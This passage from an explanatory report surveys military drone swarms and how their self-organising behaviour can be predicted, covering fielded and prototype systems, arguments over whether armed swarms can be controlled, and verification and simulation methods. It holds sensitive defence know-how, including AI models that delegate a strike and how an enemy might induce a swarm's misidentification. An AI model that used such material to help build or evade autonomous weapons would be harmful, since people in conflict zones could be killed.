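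The observations don't fully support that reading. Seven drones with the same software and much the same view could each have picked the same cluster of cars without communicating. The circle is better evidence of coordination, because the drones had to keep their distance from one another, but simulated birds in Couzin and colleagues' model do that without any joint decision. Observers on the ground could not see the drones' orders or any messages between them.

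Russia has also kept changing the drone's radio equipment. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-phone modems, while those from October and November had no external communication system. In February 2026, Beskrestnov reported that Russia had fitted the drones with Chinese mesh modems, which pass messages from drone to drone (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones*). If a V2U can now signal to the others which target it has taken, a blocked view need no longer make a drone go out of turn, though a split in the network could cause a similar mistake. The coloured queue may therefore belong to a version that Russia has already replaced.

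### Other Russian projects and Chinese work

Russian developers make stronger claims about systems for which there is less evidence of combat use. *Russia successfully tests swarm drone attack tactics, developer says*, from the state news agency TASS, reports a test in which three drones of the Supercam family found an armoured vehicle and simulated its destruction after an operator confirmed the command. The developer said that such drones assign roles automatically. *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), from the state-owned outlet Sputnik, reports a claim that one operator can control up to ten Supercam drones, while an onboard neural network decides the order of attack and which drone inspects the damage.

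If the claim about the neural network is true, the designers defined the roles but training shaped which drone fills each one, so there may be no written rule that explains why a particular drone attacks first.

Only one maker, the Russian company Kronshtadt, explicitly claims that its drones can hand over leadership. In 2021 it presented a concept in which a large drone, Grom, directs up to ten smaller ones. The swarm was supposed to redistribute tasks and transfer leadership during flight. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone has fielded it, and Ukrainian soldiers did not report any use of it to CSIS. Grom was still in development in 2024.

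A smaller team has tried to write swarm software using a commercial AI model. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) summarises a report by Anthropic, which makes the model. The team's system was meant to let drones exchange information and continue after losses. A compact language model would determine whether a drone attacked, kept watch or returned to base. Anthropic blocked the team's accounts, and the summary mentions no flight in combat.

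Chinese organisations have demonstrated large groups of drones, but there is little public information about how those drones organise themselves. The state company CETC announced a flight of 119 small fixed-wing drones in 2017. Bates and Quick single out China for research on distributed systems that keep machines coordinated over wireless links. In a civilian experiment in 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Each drone planned its own path and shared it with the others, so the group needed no leader to avoid collisions. The experiment shows technical skill, but it doesn't show what the Chinese armed forces have in service.

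### Orchestration software

Much of the recent American effort has gone into orchestration software, which connects the commander to the drones. The software can assign each task to a particular drone, or give the whole order to a group of drones that divides the work itself. The drones organise themselves only in the second case, although an operator might see the same screen in both.

Fury, a system from the American start-up Scout AI, uses AI models at several levels. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a test in California:

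1. A person entered a command.
2. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, planned the mission and delegated parts of it.
3. Smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters each, ran on a ground vehicle and on drones. They gave commands to the software that steered each machine.
4. The vehicle drove to its destination and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck.

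Fury has a chain of command between programs, but its designers set the ranks in advance and they do not change. The large model chooses tasks and delegates them to the smaller models. Jacobs does not describe what the smaller models would do if they lost contact with the large one. Scout AI expected to need at least another year of development before the system was ready to deploy.

The Pentagon opened a competition for orchestration software on 13 January 2026, with prizes of up to $100 million. Defense One reported that the Pentagon wanted software that could understand, task and coordinate autonomous systems "at the fleet level", whatever vehicles the fleet contained. Commanders should be able to state the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities, in plain language. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that orders could come by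 voice, text or touch, and that operators must understand what the system is doing and why. The rounds of the competition get harder, and a company that fails to complete one is eliminated.

Language models can have a narrow role in such software. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two of the competing companies. Unnamed people familiar with the work said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

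On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced progress on the same programme, now called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. According to the statement, relayed in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles in several domains, such as air and sea. A senior official said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The Pentagon plans to publish results after the competition ends.

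The vehicles do not have to choose a leader under any of these published requirements. If all the planning runs on the operator's side, the fleet also needs instructions for when the link fails.

### Budgets and a new command

Replicator was an earlier Pentagon initiative to buy thousands of cheap drones quickly. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* lists the lack of software to command large mixed swarms among the reasons it failed. The Pentagon folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025. The group's budget was $225.9 million for 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. Some members of Congress also doubted whether Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous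 weapons, was suited to this scale.

In July 2026 the group became part of a new office for unmanned systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Congress must approve a command of this kind. It would be a human headquarters, so creating it doesn't determine how drones rank each other in flight.

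### Does any fielded swarm build its own chain of command?

In the table, "claim" marks a statement by a maker, developer or sponsor that no independent test has confirmed.

| System | Date | Units | Who assigns roles | If a leading unit is lost | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix | 2016 | 103 | The drones (claim) | No leader to replace; the others adjust (claim) | Pentagon |
| CODE | 2018 | Up to 6 real and 24 simulated | The aircraft, within a commander's objectives (claim) | Designed to adapt to losses (claim) | DARPA |
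| OFFSET | 2021 | 130 real and 30 simulated | Operator picks tactics; software assigns robots (claim) | Unknown | Raytheon BBN |
| Israeli swarm in Gaza | 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The Straits Times |
| Pasika | In use by 2026 | Unknown | Operator picks the targets | Unknown | The Straits Times |
| Swarmer | 2025–2026 | Usually 3 in combat; up to 25 in tests (claim) | Equipment sets the main roles; drones set the order of attack (claim) | Reacts to losses, but replacement of the reconnaissance drone is unknown | Cherevko; UNITED24 Media; Militarnyi |
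| Auterion | 2026 | 5 | Operator picks the aim points | Another drone takes over a lost drone's target (claim) | InternetUA; The Straits Times |
| Hivemind on LUCAS | 2026 pilot | Unknown | Drones coordinate; operator decides on strikes (claim) | Unknown | Breaking Defense |
| V2U | Since 2025 | 2 to 7 | People, through the colours | Next drone takes over after a miss; others regroup after a loss | The Straits Times; CSIS |
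| Supercam group | 2026 | Up to 10 | Neural network (claim) | Unknown | Sputnik |
| Grom | 2021 concept | Up to 10 under one large drone | Grom (claim) | Leadership passes to another drone (claim) | CSIS |
| Fury | Prototype | One vehicle and its drones | Large model delegates to smaller ones (claim) | Unknown | Jacobs |
| CETC flight | 2017 | 119 | Unknown | Unknown | CETC |

No public source documents a fielded military swarm that builds a multi-level hierarchy by itself. Fury, a prototype, has several levels, but its designers set them. Kronshtadt's concept comes closest to a chain of command that repairs itself, but there is no sign that it works. Systems that have been used in combat mostly divide up targets or decide which member attacks first. In the laboratory, Zhu and colleagues' robots have gone further by building a tree of command and replacing the robot at the top.

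Secret programmes may be more advanced. CSIS argues that Russia has readily used half-finished systems in combat, so a working swarm of Kronshtadt's type would probably have appeared in Ukraine. The argument is reasonable for Russia, because Ukrainian specialists take apart its wrecked drones. It doesn't apply to China, because there is no comparable supply of wreckage.

### Are true swarms already in use?

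Bates and Quick found no true swarm anywhere in August 2025. Reports of Swarmer's combat missions appeared a month later, citing analysts who called the missions the first known routine use of swarm technology in war. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) state that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

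The two sides largely disagree about definitions. Three drones that decide their own order of attack meet the UNIDIR definition of a swarm. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Swarmer's drones also meet Bates and Quick's stricter definition, which requires a shared picture of the battle and joint decisions without a designated leader. The figure of 100,000 doesn't resolve this, because it counts missions the software supported, not missions in which several drones coordinated. Like Bates, Fink and Westlake have a commercial interest, since they write that they develop the kind of system they recommend.

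Other observers take a middle position. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said that Ukraine's operations were not yet a full swarm in the strictest sense but were an important milestone, according to Firstpost. Militarnyi credits Swarmer with elements of real swarm behaviour but concludes that neither side has achieved coordinated swarming at scale.

The largest attacks of the war have required the least coordination between drones. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed drones at a time, mostly along assigned routes, and Militarnyi finds no public evidence that they negotiate targets or reorganise after losses. People planned Ukraine's June 2025 strike on Russian air bases, which used 117 drones and took 18 months to prepare. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that a focus on fully autonomous, collectively intelligent swarms overlooks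 nearer-term gains, such as a salvo under one operator that responds automatically to threats.

In 2026, some Ukrainian analysts expected that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away. According to The Straits Times, this is largely because the radio mesh networks that let drones share data are hard to extend to larger groups.

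## What it means to predict a self-organising group

Before launching a swarm, a commander needs some idea of what it will do. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can say what it will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. For a self-organising group, the question of what it will do has at least four parts, and answering one well may not help with the others.

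### Four things to predict

Suppose that any of the nine drones can lead, that all hold the same orders, and that they elect a leader by random waits, as in Raft. Before launch, people might want to predict:

- the group's result, such as whether it will photograph the whole valley by noon
- the shape of its organisation, such as how many leaders and levels it will have
- the holder of each post, such as which drone will lead
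- what the operator in charge will expect the group to do.

While the radio links hold, the group will almost certainly settle on one leader. Raft never allows two winners in one term, and if one election in ten ends in a tie, the drones will have a leader within three elections 99.9% of the time. Which drone will lead is much harder to predict. All nine draw their waiting times from the same range, so each has a one-in-nine chance. The chance of correctly guessing the first leader and the next two successors in order is one in 504.

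The table compares this election with two other ways of getting a leader, again with all links working.

| | Election by random waits | Lowest tail number leads | Leader emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Depends on fog, batteries and enemy fire | Depends on the same things | Depends on the same things |
| Shape | One leader, eight followers | One leader, eight followers | Unknown before launch |
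| Holder | One chance in nine for each drone | Drone 1 | Unknown, and the rules give no odds |
| What an operator who has read the rules expects | A leader, but no particular one | Drone 1 | Perhaps no leader at all |

Knowing which drone will lead may not help much in predicting the result. Under the tail-number rule, everyone knows in advance that drone 1 will lead, but fog may still stop the search. Nobody can name the leader in advance when it is chosen by random waits, but that matters only if some drones would run the search worse than others. If drone 5 has a weak radio and loses half the group whenever it leads, for example, there is a one-in-nine chance that it will be elected and the search will go poorly.

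Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define predictability as the degree to which the operator can tell in advance how the swarm will interpret instructions and carry out a task. By this definition, the same software can be predictable for one operator and unpredictable for another. An operator who has seen drone 3 win three elections in a row may expect it to win the fourth, although its chance is still one in nine. An engineer's accurate forecast of the odds does not help if the operator then keeps watching drone 3 while drone 8 gives the orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli include training and the information available before launch among the factors that determine how well people can foresee a swarm's behaviour.

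### Weak emergence

Engineers can work out some group patterns with a short calculation, but others take much more work. The philosopher Mark Bedau described the harder kind in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He called a pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the behaviour of the parts and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system.

The Game of Life, a program on a grid of cells, is a standard illustration. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before settling down. The rules fit into one sentence, but nobody has a formula that yields this number, and people found it by running the program.

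Bedau's test is stricter than De Wolf and Holvoet's. The volume of a gas, which De Wolf and Holvoet use as an example of emergence, is not weakly emergent by Bedau's test, because it can be calculated from the temperature, pressure and amount of gas with a one-line formula.

Both kinds of pattern can appear in one swarm. If camera drones turn away whenever they come within 200 metres of each other, an engineer can see from the rule that they will tend to spread out. But the engineer would probably have to simulate the whole flight to find out where drone 2 will be after an hour.

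An engineer can predict a weakly emergent pattern only by working through every step that leads to it, with the right inputs for each one. Prediction is still possible in advance, because a computer can often simulate an hour's flight in much less than an hour. The pattern is not random, since a simulation with the same rules, starting positions and later inputs produces the same pattern every time.

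The main difficulty in predicting a real swarm is measuring the inputs, such as each drone's starting position, precisely enough. Suppose that an error in a drone's starting position doubles every minute. An error of one metre grows to about a kilometre in ten minutes. Measuring the position to the nearest millimetre delays this by only another ten minutes. In other swarms, small errors shrink, for example when every drone keeps returning to an assigned strip.

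### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study of military AI, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its task in use compared with testing. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions in the field, which depends on the place and the situation as well as the software.

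The nine drones could follow their search rules without error in 500 test flights and again over the valley, and their operator still couldn't say where drone 2 would be at 10.40, because it might turn aside to photograph a lorry nobody knew was there. The swarm would be technically predictable but operationally hard to predict. Designers want this to some extent, because a swarm could not react to anything new if people knew its every movement in advance. An event page from UNIDIR leaves open how much unpredictability is inherent in any complex autonomous weapon in real use.

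People can often predict the response to a situation without being able to predict the situation itself. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare a swarm's library of stored behaviours with the standing procedures that armies give their personnel. Nobody can foresee how an operation will develop, but the procedures make the reaction to each development more predictable. The tail-number rule likewise lets people predict which drone will succeed drone 1, but not when. Designers have much less information for making such predictions when leadership emerges from training.

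### The argument that armed swarms are uncontrollable

Some critics conclude from the unpredictability of swarms that nobody can control them. Written out in full, the case against arming them has four steps:

1. Nobody can deduce emergent behaviour from the rules of the individual units.
2. Nobody can predict what they cannot deduce.
3. Nobody can control what they cannot predict.
4. Armed forces must not arm what they cannot control.

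Most critics defend only part of this chain. Some experts told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that swarms are inherently unpredictable, so people could not control them in an appropriate or meaningful way. Some participants in 2016 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also called them inherently unpredictable. HOLO's *Beware the Swarming AI Killer Robots* (2024) quotes the security scholar Michael Klare, who similarly fears that autonomous weapons might jointly adopt tactics that nobody programmed into any of them. Article 36, a weapons policy campaign group, supports a version of the third step. It argues that users need to understand a system well enough to keep control, because otherwise they lose predictability.

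In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (2025), the media scholar Hälterlein studies public documents, mostly about the American armed forces. He argues that engineers who imitate natural swarms also reproduce their dangers. Because the units affect one another, a small local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the whole group. Failures may start in the exchanges between robots, in an operator's intervention that has unexpected side effects, or in surroundings the designers didn't anticipate. Hälterlein concludes that neither a person who can abort the mission nor instructions programmed in advance can eliminate the risk of an unintended attack.

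He then describes how military thinkers still hope to keep control. Designers adjust the rules that each robot follows, or the numbers in those rules, and the commander sets the mission but leaves its execution to the swarm. Hälterlein quotes a 2003 book from a Pentagon research programme that describes control as keeping behaviour within acceptable bounds and says that people can do this only indirectly. A commander who interferes too little allows harmful behaviour, but interfering too much makes the swarm less adaptable and may cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

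Hälterlein does not take the fourth step. He explicitly rejects simply accepting whatever a swarm does, and wants lawyers to examine the control that people and machines exercise together. He also reserves the word "swarm" for self-organised groups of "intelligent" robots, so his argument applies less clearly to many of the groups now in combat, such as Swarmer's groups of three.

His evidence comes from documents, not from measurements of how often swarms fail. His conclusion that nobody can *eliminate* the risk is also weaker than the claim that nobody can control a swarm, since every weapon carries some risk of hitting something its user did not intend.

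### Prediction without deduction

If a swarm's behaviour is emergent only in Bedau's weak sense, people can deduce it by simulating the swarm, because a simulation is a deduction with many steps. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli claim only that there seems to be no general method for explaining how individual rules produce group behaviour. They also found that experts disagree about prediction. Some think people can predict certain simple emergent behaviours, though the details are much harder to predict.

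Some self-organised behaviour is not emergent. For example, one can prove without simulation that the Raft algorithm never elects two leaders in the same term, so emergence is no reason to think elected leadership is unpredictable in this respect.

People also predict many things they cannot deduce. Life insurers can forecast roughly how many of their customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, if a swarm photographs the whole valley in 380 of 400 test flights, its operator can expect it to succeed about 95% of the time in similar conditions, even if nobody can explain the 20 failures.

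Such a forecast covers many flights, so the operator cannot use it to tell whether today's will fail. That may be acceptable for a search, which the swarm can repeat, but less so for a strike. Testing can also miss rare disasters. A swarm that attacked the wrong target once in every 100 flights on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 test flights without doing so. Engineers have other methods of calculation and verification, but these examples show that the second step of the argument does not always hold.

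### Control without a forecast

Designers can control part of a swarm's behaviour without predicting it, by giving each drone a limit that it checks throughout the flight. A thermostat similarly keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off.

Take the rule from the first section that no drone may leave the search area. Suppose that each drone flies at 20 metres per second, checks its position once a second, needs 60 metres to turn round and may be wrong about its position by 10 metres. It can fly 20 metres between checks, so it has to start its turn at least 90 metres before the edge:

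20 + 60 + 10 = 90

If these figures are right and the drone obeys the rule, it stays inside, and nobody has to predict where it will fly next.

This example shows that control doesn't require predicting everything a group will do. But when designers set a bound, they still make a limited prediction that the drone will stay in the area. A more defensible requirement is that people must be able to predict whatever they need to control. For an armed swarm, that might include where and what it can attack and when it must stop.

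The four-step argument does not distinguish between these kinds of prediction. Because emergent behaviour is hard to deduce, people may be unable to forecast the exact course of a flight or which drone will lead. But they lose control only if they also cannot forecast or limit the results that matter. Article 36's demand for understanding still applies, since an operator has to know which limits hold and under what conditions.

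Some limits are much easier to write than others. In Swarm Forge, drones proposed civilian pickup trucks outside the boundary as targets. A working boundary rule would have excluded those trucks, but not a similar truck parked inside the boundary. A rule against attacking civilian vehicles would cover both cases, but it would work only if the drone could recognise a civilian vehicle, which the software seems to have failed to do.

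The final step, that armed forces must not arm what they cannot control, is a moral and legal claim. Its plausibility depends on what "control" means. If it means steering a weapon until it hits, the rule would ban ordinary artillery shells, which nobody can redirect after firing. The rule is far more reasonable if control means keeping the harm within limits that people have set, but then it would not ban every armed swarm, because some swarms could meet it in some places.

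Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that the need for predictability varies with the mission. Resilience and speed may matter most in an attack that tries to overwhelm air defences with numbers. In an attack on targets with little protection, users may value predictability more than speed. The surroundings also matter. A swarm that is acceptable over open sea may be unacceptable over a town, where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians.

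### Enemy, weather and terrain

Defenders of the uncontrollability argument can reply that all these answers depend on a model of the world, and that war will not match it. A simulation needs a description of the surroundings, test flights have to resemble the mission, and the 90-metre margin works only if a drone's estimate of its position is roughly right. *Meaningful human control* (2021) argues more generally that AI systems act in an open world, so nobody can predict precisely how people and such systems will behave together.

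The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, similarly argues that testers can't rely on a statistical sample of missions and environments, because they probably don't know how often each situation will occur, even when there is no enemy. Four hundred flights over dry farmland in June, for instance, are weak evidence of what will happen over a town in a snowstorm. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* notes that AI systems that behave predictably in simulations often don't in the field, where they meet unexpected inputs, changing conditions and deception. When UNIDIR released a later report on data and autonomous systems, its author, Holland Michel, called the ways such systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

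Unlike bad weather, an enemy can deliberately cause a swarm to make mistakes. Suppose that, in random conditions, a swarm mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher in one situation out of 10,000, when light falls on the bus at a certain angle. An enemy who discovers this can recreate the right conditions every time, so the one-in-10,000 rate no longer predicts how likely the mistake is in the next attack.

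The reply is therefore a strong objection to forecasts that assume the future will resemble the tests. Its strength against a bound depends on what has to be measured to enforce that bound. If the enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift a drone's apparent position by 500 metres, a margin of 90 metres won't keep it inside the area. An onboard clock that disarms the warhead after 30 minutes is much harder to deceive, because it needs neither a map nor a radio link. But the clock doesn't limit what the drone hits during those 30 minutes.

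Enemy action, weather and terrain also make predictions about a single autonomous drone fail, so they are not an objection to self-organisation in particular. In a swarm, however, mistakes can spread, as when drones follow a neighbour with a faulty compass. A swarm can also catch some mistakes, because eight drones with correct positions can detect that a ninth is reporting an impossible one, but this check fails if all nine receive the same false signal.

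## Methods of prediction and how far each reaches

Engineers predict what a swarm will do in four main ways: calculating averages, searching every state the swarm could reach, sampling many simulated flights, and training a program on recorded movements. The first three require knowledge of the swarm's rules, so they mainly help the side that built it. A trained program can work from movements alone, so a defender can also use it on an enemy's swarm if there are labelled examples to train it on.

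### Rate equations

A rate equation follows the share of a swarm in each role and ignores which unit is where. Suppose that drones move between a search team, A, and a reserve. Each drone in A leaves at rate a, and each drone in reserve joins A at rate b. If x is the share of the swarm in A, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = b(1 − x) − a·x

The share settles at x = b/(a + b), where the two flows cancel out. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 per minute, that is two thirds. The gap between the share and this value halves every 2.3 minutes, so a swarm that starts entirely in reserve closes about 95% of the gap in ten minutes.

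For nine drones, the equation gives an average of six in team A. If the drones switch independently of one another, the typical deviation from the average is √(N·x·(1 − x)), where N is the number of drones, which comes to 1.4 drones here. The team has exactly six members only 27% of the time, and three or fewer 4% of the time. For 900 drones, the forecast is 600, give or take 14. The deviation grows only tenfold when the swarm grows a hundredfold, so the method suits large swarms much better than the small groups now in combat.

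Engineers use rate equations because exact models, which keep track of chance, quickly become intractable. *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* makes this point and applies rate equations to robots that divide themselves between two tasks, with switching rates averaged over all robots and their histories. *Strategic Sacrifice* (2024) uses similar equations to estimate the productivity of an inspection swarm whose robots switch modes and sometimes get lost.

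Models that predict a group's average behaviour can be accurate even for small groups. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* cites work on ants in which the average model agreed with the exact one for as few as ten ants. But a commander launches a single group, and the behaviour of any one group of ten can still differ from the average.

### When units copy the majority

The equation above has one resting point because each drone ignores what the others do. Suppose instead that each drone, about once a minute, looks at three others and joins whichever team most of them are in. In a very large swarm, the chance of seeing a majority for A is 3x² − 2x³, and the equation becomes

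dx/dt = (3x² − 2x³) − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

If 60% of the drones are in A, about 65% of looks favour A, so the team grows. If 40% are in A, only 35% of looks favour it, so the team shrinks. The swarm ends up either all in A or all in reserve. An exactly even split would stay even in the equation, but in a real swarm one side gains a surplus by chance, and that surplus then grows.

If someone launched 900 such drones many times from an even split, team A would end with all 900 in half the launches and with none in the other half. Its average final size would be 450, although no launch would end with that number. The equation shows the two stable outcomes, but near an even split it can't show which one a particular swarm will reach.

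Small swarms are even less predictable. If five of nine drones start in team A, the equation predicts that team A will always win. An exact calculation, in which each drone looks at three of the other eight, gives team A a 62% chance of winning. In the other 38% of launches, the smaller team takes over the whole swarm.

### Searching every state

The figure of 62% comes from listing every possible size of team A, from zero to nine, and working out the chance of moving from each size to the next. With five drones in A, each of the four outside has a 5 in 7 chance of seeing a majority for A when it looks. Each of the five inside has a 1 in 2 chance of seeing a majority for the reserve. The next switch therefore takes the team to six members with probability 8/15 and to four with probability 7/15. If P₅ is the chance that all nine end up in A when it has five members now, then

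P₅ = (8/15)·P₆ + (7/15)·P₄

There is one such equation for each size, and solving them together gives P₅ = 0.62.

Probabilistic model checking automates this. An engineer describes the units' states and the probabilities of moving between them, then writes the event to be checked as a logical formula. The tool builds every state the swarm can reach and calculates the probability of the event over all possible runs. This covers every sequence of events the model allows, including rare ones that a batch of simulations could miss.

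Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, applied a tool called PRISM to robots that gather food. Each robot searches, grabs an item, carries it home, returns empty-handed or rests. Searching costs energy and food supplies it. Their journal article *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) also uses PRISM to analyse swarms. The conference paper gives these answers:

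| Event | Robots | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| With a steady food supply, the swarm has at least its starting energy at all times after 2,000 seconds | 100–500 | 0.59 |
| With food running out, energy never falls below 95% of the starting level | 100–500 | 1 |
| With food running out, energy passes 150% of the starting level and is above it at the end | 100–500 | 0.31 |
| In a version with flexible rest periods, at least ten robots are searching at all times after 2,000 seconds | 100–200 | 0.99 |

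To handle hundreds of robots, Konur and colleagues replaced each robot's chances of changing state with equations that fix how many robots do so at each step, rounded to a whole number. They also ran PRISM over many swarm sizes and, for the figure of 0.59, over many probabilities of finding food. The 0.59 therefore seems to be the share of these settings in which the swarm keeps its energy, not the chance that a particular swarm will do so.

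They needed this simplification because the number of states grows so fast with the number of robots. PRISM can handle about 10 billion states. If each robot has five possible states and the model follows every robot separately, PRISM can handle at most 14 robots. If the model must also record how many seconds each robot has spent in its current state, up to 50, the maximum falls to four.

Counting how many robots are in each state, instead of tracking each robot separately, makes a model much smaller. There are only about 4.6 million ways to spread 100 identical robots over five states. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) recommends this method for swarms, along with symmetry reduction, which treats situations as the same if they differ only by swapping identical robots. For the nine drones, the engineer would count the six camera drones and the three relays separately. If each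 drone is in one of two teams, this gives 28 states instead of 512. But a model that only counts drones can't give the chance that drone 7 will lead.

The answers also apply only to the model, and Konur and colleagues left out of theirs the time robots spend avoiding one another. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compared PRISM's results for a robot swarm with a simulation and found a visible gap. In the simulation, the robots avoided one another more often than they carried out one of their main activities.

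### Proofs for swarms of any size

A property that holds for ten robots may fail for eleven. Checking ten, eleven and twelve in turn never finishes, and no program can settle every such question for every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, found a class of swarms for which one check is enough. They look for a threshold, a number of robots above which the answer no longer changes:

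1. The engineer builds a small abstract model. It follows a few robots exactly, as many as the property mentions. For all the others, it records only which states are occupied, and not by how many robots.
2. A procedure lists the possible courses of events in this model. It cuts off loops after a set number of repetitions, because further repetitions can't affect the property.
3. The procedure counts how many robots it takes to act out every course on the list. This number is the threshold.
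4. An ordinary model checker tests a swarm of exactly that size. If the property holds there, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails there, it fails for every larger swarm.

The method works because, in this class of swarms, adding robots can make new sequences of events possible but never rules any out. Once there are enough robots for every possible sequence to occur, adding more doesn't change whether the property holds.

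The method requires all robots to run the same program, or one of a few programs, and to have a finite number of states. They must move in step on a finite grid whose opposite edges join up. Each robot can react to which actions its neighbours take, but not to how many neighbours take them, so the method doesn't directly cover rules that count votes, such as Raft's majority rule.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on an algorithm meant to gather robots into one cluster. On a five-by-five grid, they checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The property fails at the threshold of 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm. Simulations could not have proved this, however many were run.

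The proof doesn't cover swarms below the threshold. If the threshold is 16, an engineer with nine drones would have to check a nine-drone swarm directly. A swarm that starts with 20 drones and loses five also no longer has the guarantee.

Other kinds of swarm may have no threshold. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that many systems of variable size lack one even for basic properties. Adding chance also makes the problem harder. Lomuscio and Pirovano show in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* that no procedure can always answer questions about probabilities when the number of units is unknown, and their own procedure settles only some cases.

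### Simulating and counting failures

Engineers can also run a simulation many times and count how often the swarm fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no run fails, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%.

If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million flights would take about three million runs without a failure.

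In statistical model checking, a program tests a logical formula on a random sample of runs instead of on all possible runs. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the swarm, so sampling avoids the explosion in the number of states that limits exhaustive model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, by Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, applies both methods to a swarm of flying vehicles that search for a target.

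The runs have to be independent in whatever might cause the failure. Suppose an engineer simulates 100 flights in each of 30 randomly chosen weather records and sees no failure. That makes 3,000 runs but only 30 samples of weather. If the swarm always fails in one rare kind of weather, the lack of failures shows only that this weather occurs less than about 10% of the time.

Even with perfect sampling, the 0.1% limit holds only for the simulated conditions. If the simulated radios never pick up interference from a neighbour's motor, three million runs will not show what happens when real radios do.

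### From simulation to real robots

Laboratory tests suggest that simulations can forecast some things well. The nervous-system robots held their formation almost as accurately as simulated ones. Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *SyncSBC*, tested how closely robots can time a joint change of behaviour. With their method, the average delay between the earliest and latest robot was under one second in simulation and under three seconds with eight real robots. With simpler methods, it was more than 10 seconds in simulation and more than 15 with real robots. The simulation therefore predicted the ranking of the methods better than the delays. However, the results for real robots seem to come from one run of each method.

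There is much less evidence for military swarms. For *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) looked for recordings of real swarms fighting each other. They found data from about ten engagements in a competition between military academies, but vehicle failures and communication problems made it of little use. They write that usable public data on the necessary scale probably does not exist.

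With so few flights, nobody can precisely measure the gap between simulated and real failure rates. Ten real engagements without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 26%. If the true rate were 5%, which is 50 times the upper limit implied by 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing no failures in ten flights.

### Programs that learn to recognise a swarm's behaviour

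A defender usually doesn't have an enemy swarm's software, so Peltier and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise an attacking swarm's tactics from its movements. They simulated four tactics. Attackers either shared out targets among themselves or each went for a nearby one, and they either chased a target's present position or flew to where it would be. Unarmed defenders flew towards the attackers to provoke a reaction.

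The networks identified the right tactic 97% of the time after 20 time steps of engagements that lasted up to 58, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers added 50% noise to the measurements. The method worked for swarms of 10 to 100 attackers.

A follow-up study, *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs* (Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues, 2025), examined how networks perform when conditions differ from those in training. Networks trained on one pattern of defender movement did badly when the defenders moved very differently. A network trained on all five patterns exceeded 90% accuracy for every pattern except flying straight at the attackers. That pattern gave the attackers little reason to manoeuvre. Another network, trained with varying numbers of defenders, reached 75 to 94% accuracy when only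 two to five defenders faced ten attackers.

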